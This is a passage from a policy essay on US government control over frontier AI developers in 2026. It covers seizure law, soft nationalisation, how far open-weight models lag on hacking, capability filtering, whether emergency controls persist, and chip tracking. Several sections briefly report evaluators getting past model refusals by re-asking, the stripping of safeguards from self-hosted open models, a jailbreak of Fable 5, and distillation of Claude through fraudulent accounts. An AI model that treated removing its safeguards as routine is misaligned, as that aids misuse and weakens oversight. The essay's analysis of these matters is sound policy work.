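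An order to seize OpenAI without a statute behind it would closely resemble Truman's order to seize the steel mills. But *Youngstown* restrains a president less when he can cite a statute, as Trump's officials did in each of the disputes with Anthropic. The question in court is then what the statute allows, and judges often defer to the executive on national security.

Congress also let the most obvious power for a seizure lapse in 1953. The Defense Production Act had allowed presidents to requisition property, though Truman's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the procedure was too slow for the steel crisis. A surviving provision of the 1948 draft law lets a president take possession of a plant that refuses certain military orders, but it covers only articles and materials that Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or the atomic energy programme. A chatbot with millions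 of civilian users fits that description poorly.

If the government took over an AI company, the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment would require it to pay just compensation, normally the market value. The clause makes a takeover expensive but not illegal. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property too, so a developer forced to hand over its parameters might also have a claim to compensation. Courts are much less willing to order compensation when the government only limits whom a company may sell to, so Anthropic would have had trouble recovering its losses from those eighteen days in June.

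AI companies can make two kinds of First Amendment argument against restrictions. One is that the government is retaliating against them, as Anthropic argued in California. That argument depends on officials' motives, so a more careful government could impose the same restriction for well-documented security reasons and win. The other is that models or their answers are speech. A judge accepted that argument for encryption code in the *Bernstein* case of the 1990s, but the courts never settled the question and have barely begun to consider it for AI. Even if courts accept the speech argument, they may still uphold restrictions. In January 2025, the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the US. But Congress had passed that specific law after long debate, and it hasn't done the same for frontier models.

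### Control without ownership

People who predict the nationalisation of AI often confuse government ownership with government control. An owner can appoint a company's managers and collect its profits. A government that controls a company without owning it can veto some of its decisions, while private shareholders keep the profits and bear the losses.

Two deals from 2025 show that the government's control over a company can differ greatly from the size of its stake. The federal government acquired about a tenth of the chipmaker Intel, becoming one of its largest shareholders, but it agreed to take no board seat and has little say over how the company is run. At U.S. Steel it received a single "golden share", which is almost no stake but gives the president a lasting veto over decisions such as moving the headquarters or shifting production abroad.

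Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis applied this distinction to AI in *Soft Nationalization* (2024). They thought the government was unlikely to fully nationalise the leading AI companies. They expected it to combine many smaller measures as its security concerns grew, and to gain much of the control it wanted while the companies stayed private. They wrote nearly two years before the order against Fable 5, when the government had little say over releases. Events in 2026 have broadly matched their forecast. Officials have relied on export rules, procurement and negotiated access, and have not bought or seized a frontier developer.

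Control also suits a government that wants quick results, because it doesn't have to pay the shareholders, persuade the engineers to stay on as civil servants or find the money for the next data centre. Leicht's phrase "quasi-governmental body" describes such a company fairly well, since it still has private owners but officials have a say in its most important decisions.

### How much of a lockdown does existing law allow?

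Existing law covers the four decisions that make up Leicht's lockdown very unevenly.

| Decision | What the government can do now | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Who may build | Demand information, and perhaps direct scarce chips to chosen developers | A power to license training |
| Who may host | Restrict exports of parameters, and set conditions for its own suppliers | A general power over cloud companies serving Americans |
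| Who may release | Demand a licence for foreign access, at once and in secret | A power to forbid a release to Americans only |
| Who may use | Decide for its own agencies, and try to exclude foreigners | A power over ordinary American users |

A president can use strong powers over foreigners and military suppliers within days, but the powers over Americans at home are weak. Leicht is therefore right that a president could quickly make it extremely hard for an AI company to operate, and the company may then agree to almost anything. But officials would need a new law from Congress to openly run the whole system he describes, in which each domestic release requires permission. This limit matters most if a company resists. Anthropic gained a lot by going to court in California, and the Commerce Department would have little power to stop a developer that released a model only to verified Americans.

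In June, Commerce could interrupt Americans' access only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. If developers respond by checking every user's nationality, the next order will hurt Americans much less. It will also be easier to keep in place, because the people it shuts out can't vote in American elections.

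## Can open-weight models stay available?

Leicht expects officials to lose patience with open-weight models first, because nobody can guard or recall a model once its parameters are public. But in 2026 US officials delayed or suspended several closed American models, while American companies remained free to download and run the best Chinese open ones. Pressure on open models is nevertheless growing, and the technical fix Leicht hopes for suits biological risks much better than hacking.

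### Why guardrails fail once a model is public

The classifier that ended the dispute over Fable 5 is a program separate from the model. It works because Anthropic runs it on its own servers, where customers can't switch it off. Someone who runs a downloaded model on their own machine can leave the classifier out, so Leicht is slightly wrong to write that users of an open model can train such guardrails out. They may have to train the model itself to stop refusing requests, but according to UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, that is often easy.

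A developer that publishes a model also gives up the chance to monitor users, ban them, repair a weak safeguard or withdraw the model. The safeguards on the leading open models have been weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese model, refused some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2, from the Beijing company Z.ai, would help to develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models CAISI compared it with. CAISI added that people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, however robust.

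### How far behind are the open models?

The latest measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *Open-weight models* reports that, as of 16 October 2026, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, which combines a model's results into a single score. GLM-5.3 matched the score that the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

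CAISI uses a similar approach, with a statistical method like those used to score some school exams. On its scale, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has even odds and solves half of a set of tasks, a model 400 points ahead would have odds of ten to one and solve about 91% of them.

UK AISI compared models more directly by giving each one 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and then a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, but on the network it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

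| Who measured | Ability | Open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Overall | Best open models since January | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, April 2026 | Overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |

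Estimates of how far open models lag depend a good deal on the tests used. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the shorter figures may understate the lag.

Anthropic released Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, only to its security partners. If Epoch AI's figure of six to seven months holds, an open model of similar hacking ability would follow between 9 December 2026 and 9 January 2027. UK AISI's lowest figure, four months, gives a date of 9 October 2026. Ten months, the longest lag that UK AISI found among models from 2025, gives 9 April 2027. Restricting Mythos 5 therefore gave defenders between four and ten months to repair their software. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast on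 AI, that a four-month lag would put American defenders "on a clock".

This calculation is rough because the lag may not stay constant. UK AISI warned that its result does not predict whether open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. The first evidence suggested that they might need longer. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested a new model from Moonshot AI, another Beijing company. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, though it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, it never managed to run its own code, which the best models did for 20 flaws on average. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later published the weights.

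Followers may also depend on being able to copy frontier models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that a cheap fast follower has to see what is happening at the frontier, and perhaps distil it. He wasn't sure that followers would keep that access. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou 2026) describes new defences at Anthropic that, by the company's account, cut the reasoning text available for copying by 90 to 99 per cent. If distillation matters as much as American officials believe, such measures will leave followers further behind the frontier even if open models themselves aren't restricted.

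The dangerous models on home computers that Leicht imagines are further off than these dates suggest. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary PC. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier models from up to a year earlier. But a criminal doesn't need to own the hardware. UK AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

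### Which pressures has Washington used?

Leicht foresees pressure on open-weight models through procurement rules, hosting companies and talk of risk. Officials have mostly used talk of risk. In April Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science and technology office, accused China of taking American laboratories' intellectual property on an "industrial scale", and the State Department began to raise the accusation with other governments. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on Chinese companies guilty of theft by distillation.

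Kimi K3 came out the same month and revived talk of a ban. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), which relays an Axios report, describes officials weighing regulatory pressure, procurement limits and security warnings instead of a ban. The Commerce Department had already considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have cut off Americans without a licence from the laboratories' technology. By mid-October it had listed none of them for distillation, according to Zhou.

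In November the administration was considering a milder measure, according to *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs partly on Alibaba's Qwen, would have to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. The aim was to discourage such use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the idea had much support.

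On procurement, some government agencies have banned DeepSeek, as Quartz (2026) notes, and Congress wants to go much further. Zhou describes two proposals, neither of which was law in mid-October:

- The China FIREWALL Act, a House bill of 1 October, would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or buying software built on them.
- Section 1651 of the Senate's annual defence bill would keep the models of ten Chinese companies out of the Defense Department, along with models substantially derived from them by fine-tuning, distillation or merging.

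These proposals would affect much more than government offices. An American software company that sells to both the Pentagon and private customers would have to maintain two versions of its product or give up the Chinese model altogether. The encryption export rules of the 1990s forced a similar choice on software companies.

There is less sign of pressure on hosting companies. Airbnb said in November that its Chinese models ran only through approved American providers, so at least some American companies were still willing to host them. Officials may be pressuring others in private. The visible pressure has come from Congress and has been on customers. Two House committees opened an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese AI, wrote to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, and subpoenaed DoorDash. Senator Cotton's office published a letter warning the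 Commerce Department that defence contractors write software with Cursor, whose coding agent builds on Kimi.

The best evidence against Leicht is that the White House's own testing framework exempts open models, as *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reported. Leicht also expected opponents of control to win only marginal delays. David Sacks, no longer the White House's AI chief but still close to the president, said that "the Kimi Panic needs to stop", according to TechCentral.ie's *US v China*. 179 start-ups signed a letter against a ban, and four months later there was still no ban.

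Leicht's point about AI's dependence on infrastructure helps to explain why closed models came under government control first. Anthropic and OpenAI have offices in San Francisco and respond when the Commerce Secretary calls. Officials have much less control over an open-weight model that thousands of people have already copied, even if it worries them more.

### Can developers remove the dangerous abilities?

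Leicht wants defenders of open models to stop arguing that openness is safe and start making it safer, by permanently removing dangerous abilities from the models and devising tests to prove the removal worked.

In the best-known attempt, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data and then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They attacked the finished models by training them further on up to 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the missing material. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times better than models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training, and they lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects.

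The researchers themselves found a serious gap in the method. A filtered model lacks the dangerous facts, but it can still use them if someone supplies them in the prompt or lets it search the web. Filtering therefore helps most against people who wouldn't know what to look up. The models they tested were also small. GLM-5.3 is about 46 times as large, and a bigger model might infer more of what the filter removed.

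Rathi and Radford tested how model size affects the filtering of training data in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (2026). They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and removed individual tokens, which did less damage to neighbouring subjects than removing whole documents. Filtering worked better as the models grew. Their largest filtered model was about as good at medicine as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. That is encouraging, but even this model had fewer than two billion parameters. Losing medicine would also make a real product much less useful, so a developer would have to filter much more precisely, removing work on enhancing pathogens while keeping work on vaccines.

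Hacking ability is harder to filter out than dangerous biology. Much of the danger in biology lies in specialised facts and procedures, and a filter can look for the papers that contain them. Finding a flaw in software mostly takes the skills of a good programmer, such as reading unfamiliar code, guessing where it will break and trying again. Z.ai says it did not train GLM-5.3 as a cybersecurity model. According to KrASIA, the company says the hacking ability appeared as it gave the model longer and more varied programming work. GLM-5.3 also has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that "every gain comes from post-training". Filtering the original training text would not have removed an ability that the model gained afterwards from practice.

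An experiment that Epoch AI published on 29 October shows the other half of the difficulty. Firefox's developers make repairs public before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such repairs into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The model can find the flaw from the repair, so its prior knowledge makes little difference. Removing this ability would probably make the model worse at reading code, which is what its customers want it for.

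So Leicht's remedy fits the biological risk, on which officials have barely acted, much better than the hacking that alarmed them in 2026. His tests would also be hard to design. A developer can show that a model withstood the attacks tried in testing, but not that a cleverer attack would fail, and it can't fix the model if someone finds such an attack a year after release.

Z.ai has tried a more modest remedy. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while vetted security partners examined the model, then published them under a permissive licence. Executive Order 14409 offers the US government twice as long with a closed model. The delay lets defenders start on the most urgent repairs, but it doesn't limit what people do with the model after its release.

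### The case for openness, and the misuse

Open models help defenders too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself while OpenAI's models were attacking it. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Defenders also have reason to want open models because the filters on closed ones, including Fable 5's, can block their work as well as an attacker's.

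Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. The Firefox experiment supports him, because an attacker with GLM-5.3 could exploit a flaw before most people had an update to install. The autumn rise in attacks reported by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is weaker evidence, because the attackers used resold commercial models as well as open ones and exploited no new weaknesses. The evidence so far shows that open models make ordinary crime cheaper, but not that one has enabled an attack criminals could not otherwise have carried out.

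The economic case for keeping open-weight models available is strong. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, UK AISI paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and $6.12 for GLM-5.2. In their letter, the start-ups called a ban "a tax on intelligence". Dille (2026), in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was making a similar argument to Congress about costs. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has warned publicly about open models with hacking skills near the frontier. He may well be right, but OpenAI also loses sales to open models.

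Openness also protects customers from sudden changes. Nobody can switch off a model that a company has downloaded, whereas Fable 5 became unavailable overnight in June. The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026) warns that unpredictable access to American models "creates an opening for the PRC". Restrictions on closed models may thus push customers towards the open ones that worry officials more. Researchers benefit from openness too, since some safety work, including part of UK AISI's, requires a model's weights.

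The most persuasive argument against a ban is that it wouldn't stop the people it is aimed at. American law can stop a bank in Ohio from using Kimi K3, but not Moonshot from publishing the next version or a gang abroad from downloading it. Tom's Hardware thought even a domestic ban would be nearly impossible to enforce. Those who obeyed would mostly be defenders and ordinary businesses. A narrower rule for hospitals, power companies and the armed forces makes more sense, because the concern there is that the model itself may be insecure or hostile. Just Security has published a proposal for testing standards that would apply to open and closed models from any country. The proposal predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. The federal standards institute can't make such standards binding, but government buyers could insist on them.

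Washington has far more power over American developers of open models. Reflection AI, a start-up with about $800 million from the chipmaker Nvidia, released its first open model, Beam, in October. Officials could delay Beam's successor with a phone call, as they did with GPT-5.6. If they did, companies that wanted an open model would have even more reason to choose a Chinese one.

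## Would controls stay in place once a crisis has passed?

Most of the emergency restrictions that US officials placed on particular AI models in 2026 ended within weeks or months, but the measures they wrote as standing rules are still in force. Leicht predicts that something will survive every scare. So far something usually has, though often only a promise or a habit. He also thinks a government with the best AI could keep everyone else under control for good. That is much harder to believe, because in late 2026 the US government didn't know where hundreds of thousands of advanced chips had gone.

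### Leicht's ratchet and Higgs's

Leicht expects restrictions to begin as "hard overreach", soften in response to protest and then remain in place. He expects many people to applaud each step because each one responds to a real risk. Between scares, he expects everything to seem normal again, so opponents will relax just when they have time to act.

The economic historian Robert Higgs made the best-known argument of this kind in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of the growth of American government. Higgs argues that government expands quickly in a war or depression and shrinks afterwards, but never quite to the size it would have had without the crisis. During the emergency, the public demands action, and officials hide the cost by giving orders instead of raising taxes. They draft soldiers, for example, instead of paying enough to attract volunteers. Afterwards, the new agencies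 and the people who benefit from them fight to keep them. Higgs puts most weight on a change in beliefs, as people get used to a larger government and stop objecting to it.

Spending figures only partly support the idea that government stays larger after a crisis. Federal spending rose from about 10% of GDP in 1940 to more than 40% at the height of the Second World War, but by 1948 it had fallen to roughly 11%. The economist Randall Holcombe looked for this ratchet effect in federal spending in a 1993 article and concluded that it explains little of the growth. Sweden built one of the largest governments in the rich world even though it stayed out of both world wars.

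Higgs's evidence on legal powers is better. Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in 1917 to stop commerce with Germany. In March 1933, more than fourteen years after the war ended, President Roosevelt cited the act when he closed every bank in the country for reasons unrelated to any enemy.

Higgs studied rare and enormous crises separated by years of calm, so he could see which measures remained afterward. AI has had only one turbulent year, and there were still new scares in December. The events of 2026 can therefore only show what happens in the first months after a measure is adopted.

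### What remained of the measures of 2026

| Measure | What officials or courts withdrew | What remained in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon's "supply chain risk" designations of Anthropic, from February | A California judge blocked one of the two in August | The other, which bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them |
| Objection to wider access to Mythos, April | Anthropic had widened access by October | No rule |
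| Executive Order 14409, 2 June | Nothing | Voluntary early access, with the NSA choosing the models |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | All of them, by 30 June | Four commitments by Anthropic, and a precedent |
| Request to limit the launch of GPT-5.6, June | OpenAI launched it publicly on 9 July | No rule, but an expectation of testing first |
| Voluntary testing framework, August | Nothing | A 30-day review under unpublished criteria |
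| Rule on AI chips abroad, 16 November | Nothing | New licence requirements |

The two attacks on Anthropic fit Leicht's sequence best. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made a sweeping announcement, but the designation that followed was much narrower, and half of it survived in court. The Commerce Department relented over Fable 5 but obtained promises about future models.

Most of the lasting controls have a different origin. Officials drafted the executive order over several weeks and signed it ten days before the export controls, so it can't have grown out of them. Leicht would answer that protest softened the order too. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, fought the original version, winning a short delay and a cut in the time the government has to examine each model. That is fair, but it means the order was an ordinary compromise over a planned policy. Opponents who wait for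 officials to overreach, and then help to push them back, may therefore be focusing on the wrong measures.

The California ruling, issued after Leicht wrote, is the clearest case against him. The judge found that the designation was illegal and had no basis, as reported by Kelley (2026) in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her ruling removed a control and set a precedent that will make officials gather better evidence before they try again. A month later, the D.C. Circuit set a precedent in officials' favor. Its majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from doing national-security work, as quoted by Huamani (2026) in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

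Leicht's claim that something usually remains after a crisis is also hard to refute, because almost anything can count, including the memory of the episode. A stricter test is whether the government now has a power that it lacked before, or that nobody knew it had. The November chip rule and the surviving designation meet this test, but the testing framework doesn't, because a developer can still legally refuse. The export controls on Fable 5 are a borderline case, because Commerce showed that it could pull a model within hours but has not had to defend its reading of the law in court.

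Controls that outlast a crisis tend to suit that crisis better than the next one. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the testing arrangements are built around hacking because Mythos happened to be good at it. Early access would offer little protection against a model that could design new pathogens, because nobody can stockpile vaccines against all of them.

In *AIPolitics 21*, written while Fable 5 was still off the market, the political scientist Kyle Saunders relays a rival forecast by the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen expected the same events to recur, with both the companies and the government weaker each time. He doubted that officials could enforce a rule limiting access to US citizens, and thought the federal government incapable of running a frontier developer itself. On his view, restrictions come and go without accumulating. The Fable controls lasted eighteen days, which fits Cowen's forecast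 at least as well as Leicht's, but the promises Anthropic made to end them fit Leicht's better.

### Chip controls have moved both ways

Controls on chip exports have a longer history, and it looks less like a ratchet. The US began restricting sales of the most advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In November 2023 it extended the licence requirement to foreign subsidiaries of companies based in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went much further, requiring licences for chips worldwide and controlling the parameters of closed models (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025).

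The Trump administration abandoned that rule within months. The 2023 requirement stayed in force, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026), so on this point the controls returned to their earlier level. BIS loosened them further in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption that it would refuse licences to sell certain chips to China with case-by-case review. The law firm Pillsbury notes that this carried out President Trump's decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip in exchange for a 25% fee to the government.

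By November, with a smuggling scandal in the news, Commerce was tightening the rules again. The government has loosened the controls twice in two years, which a true ratchet would not allow. But the controls never fell to their pre-2022 level, and they have survived a change of party in the White House. This fits Higgs's more cautious claim, which allows for a partial retreat.

### Why the companies comply

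Anthropic has refused officials' requests at least once and perhaps twice, contrary to Leicht's claim that developers go along with them and "never call the bluff". In February it refused the Pentagon's terms, putting at risk a contract that Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) values at $200 million. In June, by Sacks's account, officials asked the company to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak or withdraw the model, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused. Anthropic considered the jailbreak minor. Saunders thinks both sides had a point, because the government had a real finding and made a reasonable request, but enforced it with the bluntest tool available.

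The government followed through both times. Fear of something worse is therefore the best-documented reason for compliance, and by the summer that fear was reasonable.

Real alarm is harder to measure because alarmed and intimidated companies behave in much the same way. The best evidence of real alarm is that Anthropic held back Mythos in April, apparently unprompted. Leicht suspects that developers who believe they are close to superintelligence find it comforting to hand over some of the responsibility.

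Companies also depend on the government's goodwill as a customer and on investors' confidence. On the day Anthropic lost its models, SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion. OpenAI was preparing its own offering that summer, and Saunders expected Anthropic to follow. A company preparing to sell shares has to persuade investors that its main product will still be on sale next month, and a single letter from the Commerce Department can make that impossible.

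Google is an example of how government business can influence a company. Zvi writes in *The Once And Future Fable #5* that Google DeepMind signed a Pentagon contract with vague limits on military use, although 600 employees had signed a letter against giving in. Andreas Kirsch, who is campaigning for a union there, says the company relied on trust in its leaders and had no formal safeguard when the pressure came.

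Of these motives, alarm would probably subside in a quiet year, but dependence on investors and government contracts would not. Companies might therefore keep asking for permission long after people had forgotten the scare that started the habit. That possibility supports Leicht's view better than most of the formal rules do, but an outsider would find the habit very hard to observe.

### The company that asked for a blocking power

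Two days before the Commerce Department's letter, Anthropic published an essay asking for the government to be able to block unsafe AI deployments. In a passage that Saunders quotes, the company wanted this done through "a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

Anthropic's proposal would make control harder to undo than anything in the table, because a president can quickly revoke an order but only Congress can repeal a law. The proposal would also limit what officials could do with that control. Leicht's worry about lasting power still applies, but he would probably prefer the proposal to a series of private requests.

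Accelerationists, who want AI to advance quickly with little regulation, have long accused Anthropic of encouraging government intervention. Sacks thinks binding rules lead to regulatory capture, in which large companies shape the rules to keep out smaller ones. Sam Altman of OpenAI, a competitor, called the launch of Mythos "fear-based marketing". After the letter, Adam Thierer, the R Street scholar, and Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission, suggested that Anthropic might have won, because the government had shown that it could pull a model and demand a licence for its return, and that precedent would remain after the controls ended. Saunders rightly finds this too neat an explanation. It assumes Anthropic planned an episode in which it lost its best product, when its own warnings could have backfired.

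Leicht thinks the opposition to state control is divided because Anthropic sympathises with the security officials and the libertarians dislike Anthropic. He mentions a rumour that Anthropic's founders always intended the American security state to absorb the company, and jokes that they never imagined Emil Michael, the Pentagon under secretary who negotiated with them, would be the one to do it.

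The reaction in June supports him only in part. Sacks defended the letter, though he had reportedly fought to keep the executive order voluntary. But Thierer, who complained that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature", condemned the shutdown as a serious step towards centralised control. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, called it "simply cartoonish". Dislike of Anthropic did not stop these critics from objecting, but their objections don't seem to have made much difference, since the company got its models back by negotiating with Commerce.

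### Could a lockdown last?

Leicht's stronger claim is that a government with the best models and control of the chips could watch its rivals, stay ahead of them and so keep its control for good. A new technology normally spreads because other people find cheaper ways to make it, but this government would notice anyone who tried.

Even if AI becomes as powerful as he assumes, every step is doubtful, starting with the chips.

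#### Finding the chips

Enforcement was poor in late 2026. According to one estimate, more than 450,000 advanced AI chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. Tavenner (2026) cites this estimate in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview about research at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The estimate is uncertain because researchers have to infer the total from the schemes that investigators and journalists have uncovered. Smuggling is easy partly because factories outside the US make the chips, which may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching a user.

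More intelligence would not have solved the best-known case, that of Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of routing Nvidia chips to China. Commerce investigators began examining the company in 2024. According to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026), no charges or court filings are public, and Commerce says it acted "strictly by the book". Nvidia says it never received an "is informed" letter about Megaspeed and voluntarily stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Commerce sent Anthropic that kind of letter three days after a product launch.

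On 1 December 2026, Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang acknowledged under oath that some of the company's chips had gone to China, according to a congressman quoted in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). Two days later, at a Senate hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked why the government had let the company put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). An AI system that sifted shipping records might have flagged Megaspeed sooner. But officials already suspected it, and someone still had to decide to act against a customer worth billions of dollars to an American company.

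The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, has asked Commerce for a list of every "is informed" letter since January 2025. If senators get the list, they will learn whether any AI developer besides Anthropic has received such a letter.

New rules are arriving quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department issued the 132-page rule of 16 November without the usual public comment. The rule restricts sales to overseas data centres with ties to arms-embargoed countries, and requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with sales under way have 90 days, until about mid-February 2027, to get licences.

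On 30 November Nvidia said that foreign companies renting out its chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which records each chip's location (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). The software then covered more than 100,000 chips, less than a quarter of the number that smugglers may have moved in two years.

CSET compared five ways of locating chips and found only physical inspections and signal timing adequate. For signal timing, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after ten milliseconds must come from within about 1,000 kilometres. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because the network may be congested. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, signal timing always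 caught at least as many diverted chips per dollar as inspections did. CSET recommends using inspections to follow up.

Congress may soon make some form of tracking compulsory. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a security mechanism within a year of the Act becoming law, though Commerce could choose periodic audits instead of timed signals. Discussing the version that a House committee passed in March, Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that smugglers could prepare for audits held at predictable intervals. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years.

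The chip industry's trade association called the bill's demands "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia's staff were more confident in private, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). On 3 December Scott agreed to attach three export-control bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of them would ban sales of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. None of the three bills was law yet.

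Even perfect tracking would be far from enough to enforce Leicht's lockdown. Knowing where a chip is doesn't tell the government what it is computing or for whom, and these measures all concern chips abroad. To police AI development at home, the government would have to monitor what customers do inside American data centres.

#### Staying ahead

Controlling American chips works only while rivals lack good ones of their own. Leicht told ChinaTalk that the US is far ahead largely because of its better semiconductor supply chain, and that if it paused for a few years, China might build frontier chips at scale. He was arguing against a pause, but the point also counts against a permanent lockdown, which would have to hold even after China had built a comparable supply chain. Export controls give China a strong reason to build one.

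Training also takes less computing power over time. Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better methods had halved the amount needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. If that continued, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 4,400 in three years. The government's own models would benefit too, so it could keep its lead. But a model that is dangerous today will be just as dangerous when a much smaller data centre can train it, so inspectors would have to look for smaller sites each year.

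Rivals can also copy frontier models. Zvi reports that Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for distillation. A lockdown would make this harder by reducing the number of users. It would do less to stop a spy or hacker from stealing a model's parameters, and a single theft could erase a lead of several years.

Leicht's best reply is that AI research could speed itself up so much that followers never catch the leader. That might happen, but a follower who stays two years behind will still reach today's frontier in two years. To prevent that in China, the US would need an agreement, coercion or sabotage. The claim is more plausible at home, because American law reaches the companies and their data centres. The likely result is a lockdown that holds Americans back while foreign models improve. Similar pressure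 made the encryption controls of the 1990s untenable.

#### A change of government

Most of the measures in the table rest on executive branch decisions, which a new president could reverse, as Trump did with Biden's main AI order. The Supreme Court made such reversals easier in June 2026, when it ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that presidents may dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. Any body Congress created to run the controls would probably answer to the next president.

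A new president might also decide to keep the controls. Even one who had campaigned against them would, by ending them, lose early access to every frontier model and a proven way to pressure uncooperative companies. Roosevelt, for example, made use of the Trading with the Enemy Act, which he had inherited. Congress can make controls harder to remove by writing them into law, but it can also set an end date. If the Blackwell ban becomes law this month, its minimum term will end around mid-2028, a few months before the next presidential election.

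## Should security agencies be trusted with control of frontier AI?

Security agencies are probably better than AI companies at keeping spies out of a laboratory, and the companies' chief executives are unelected. These are good reasons for the government to have a role, but much weaker reasons for letting a few officials decide in secret who may build and use the best models, because officials with that power could also use AI to protect their own position.

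### The case for a government project

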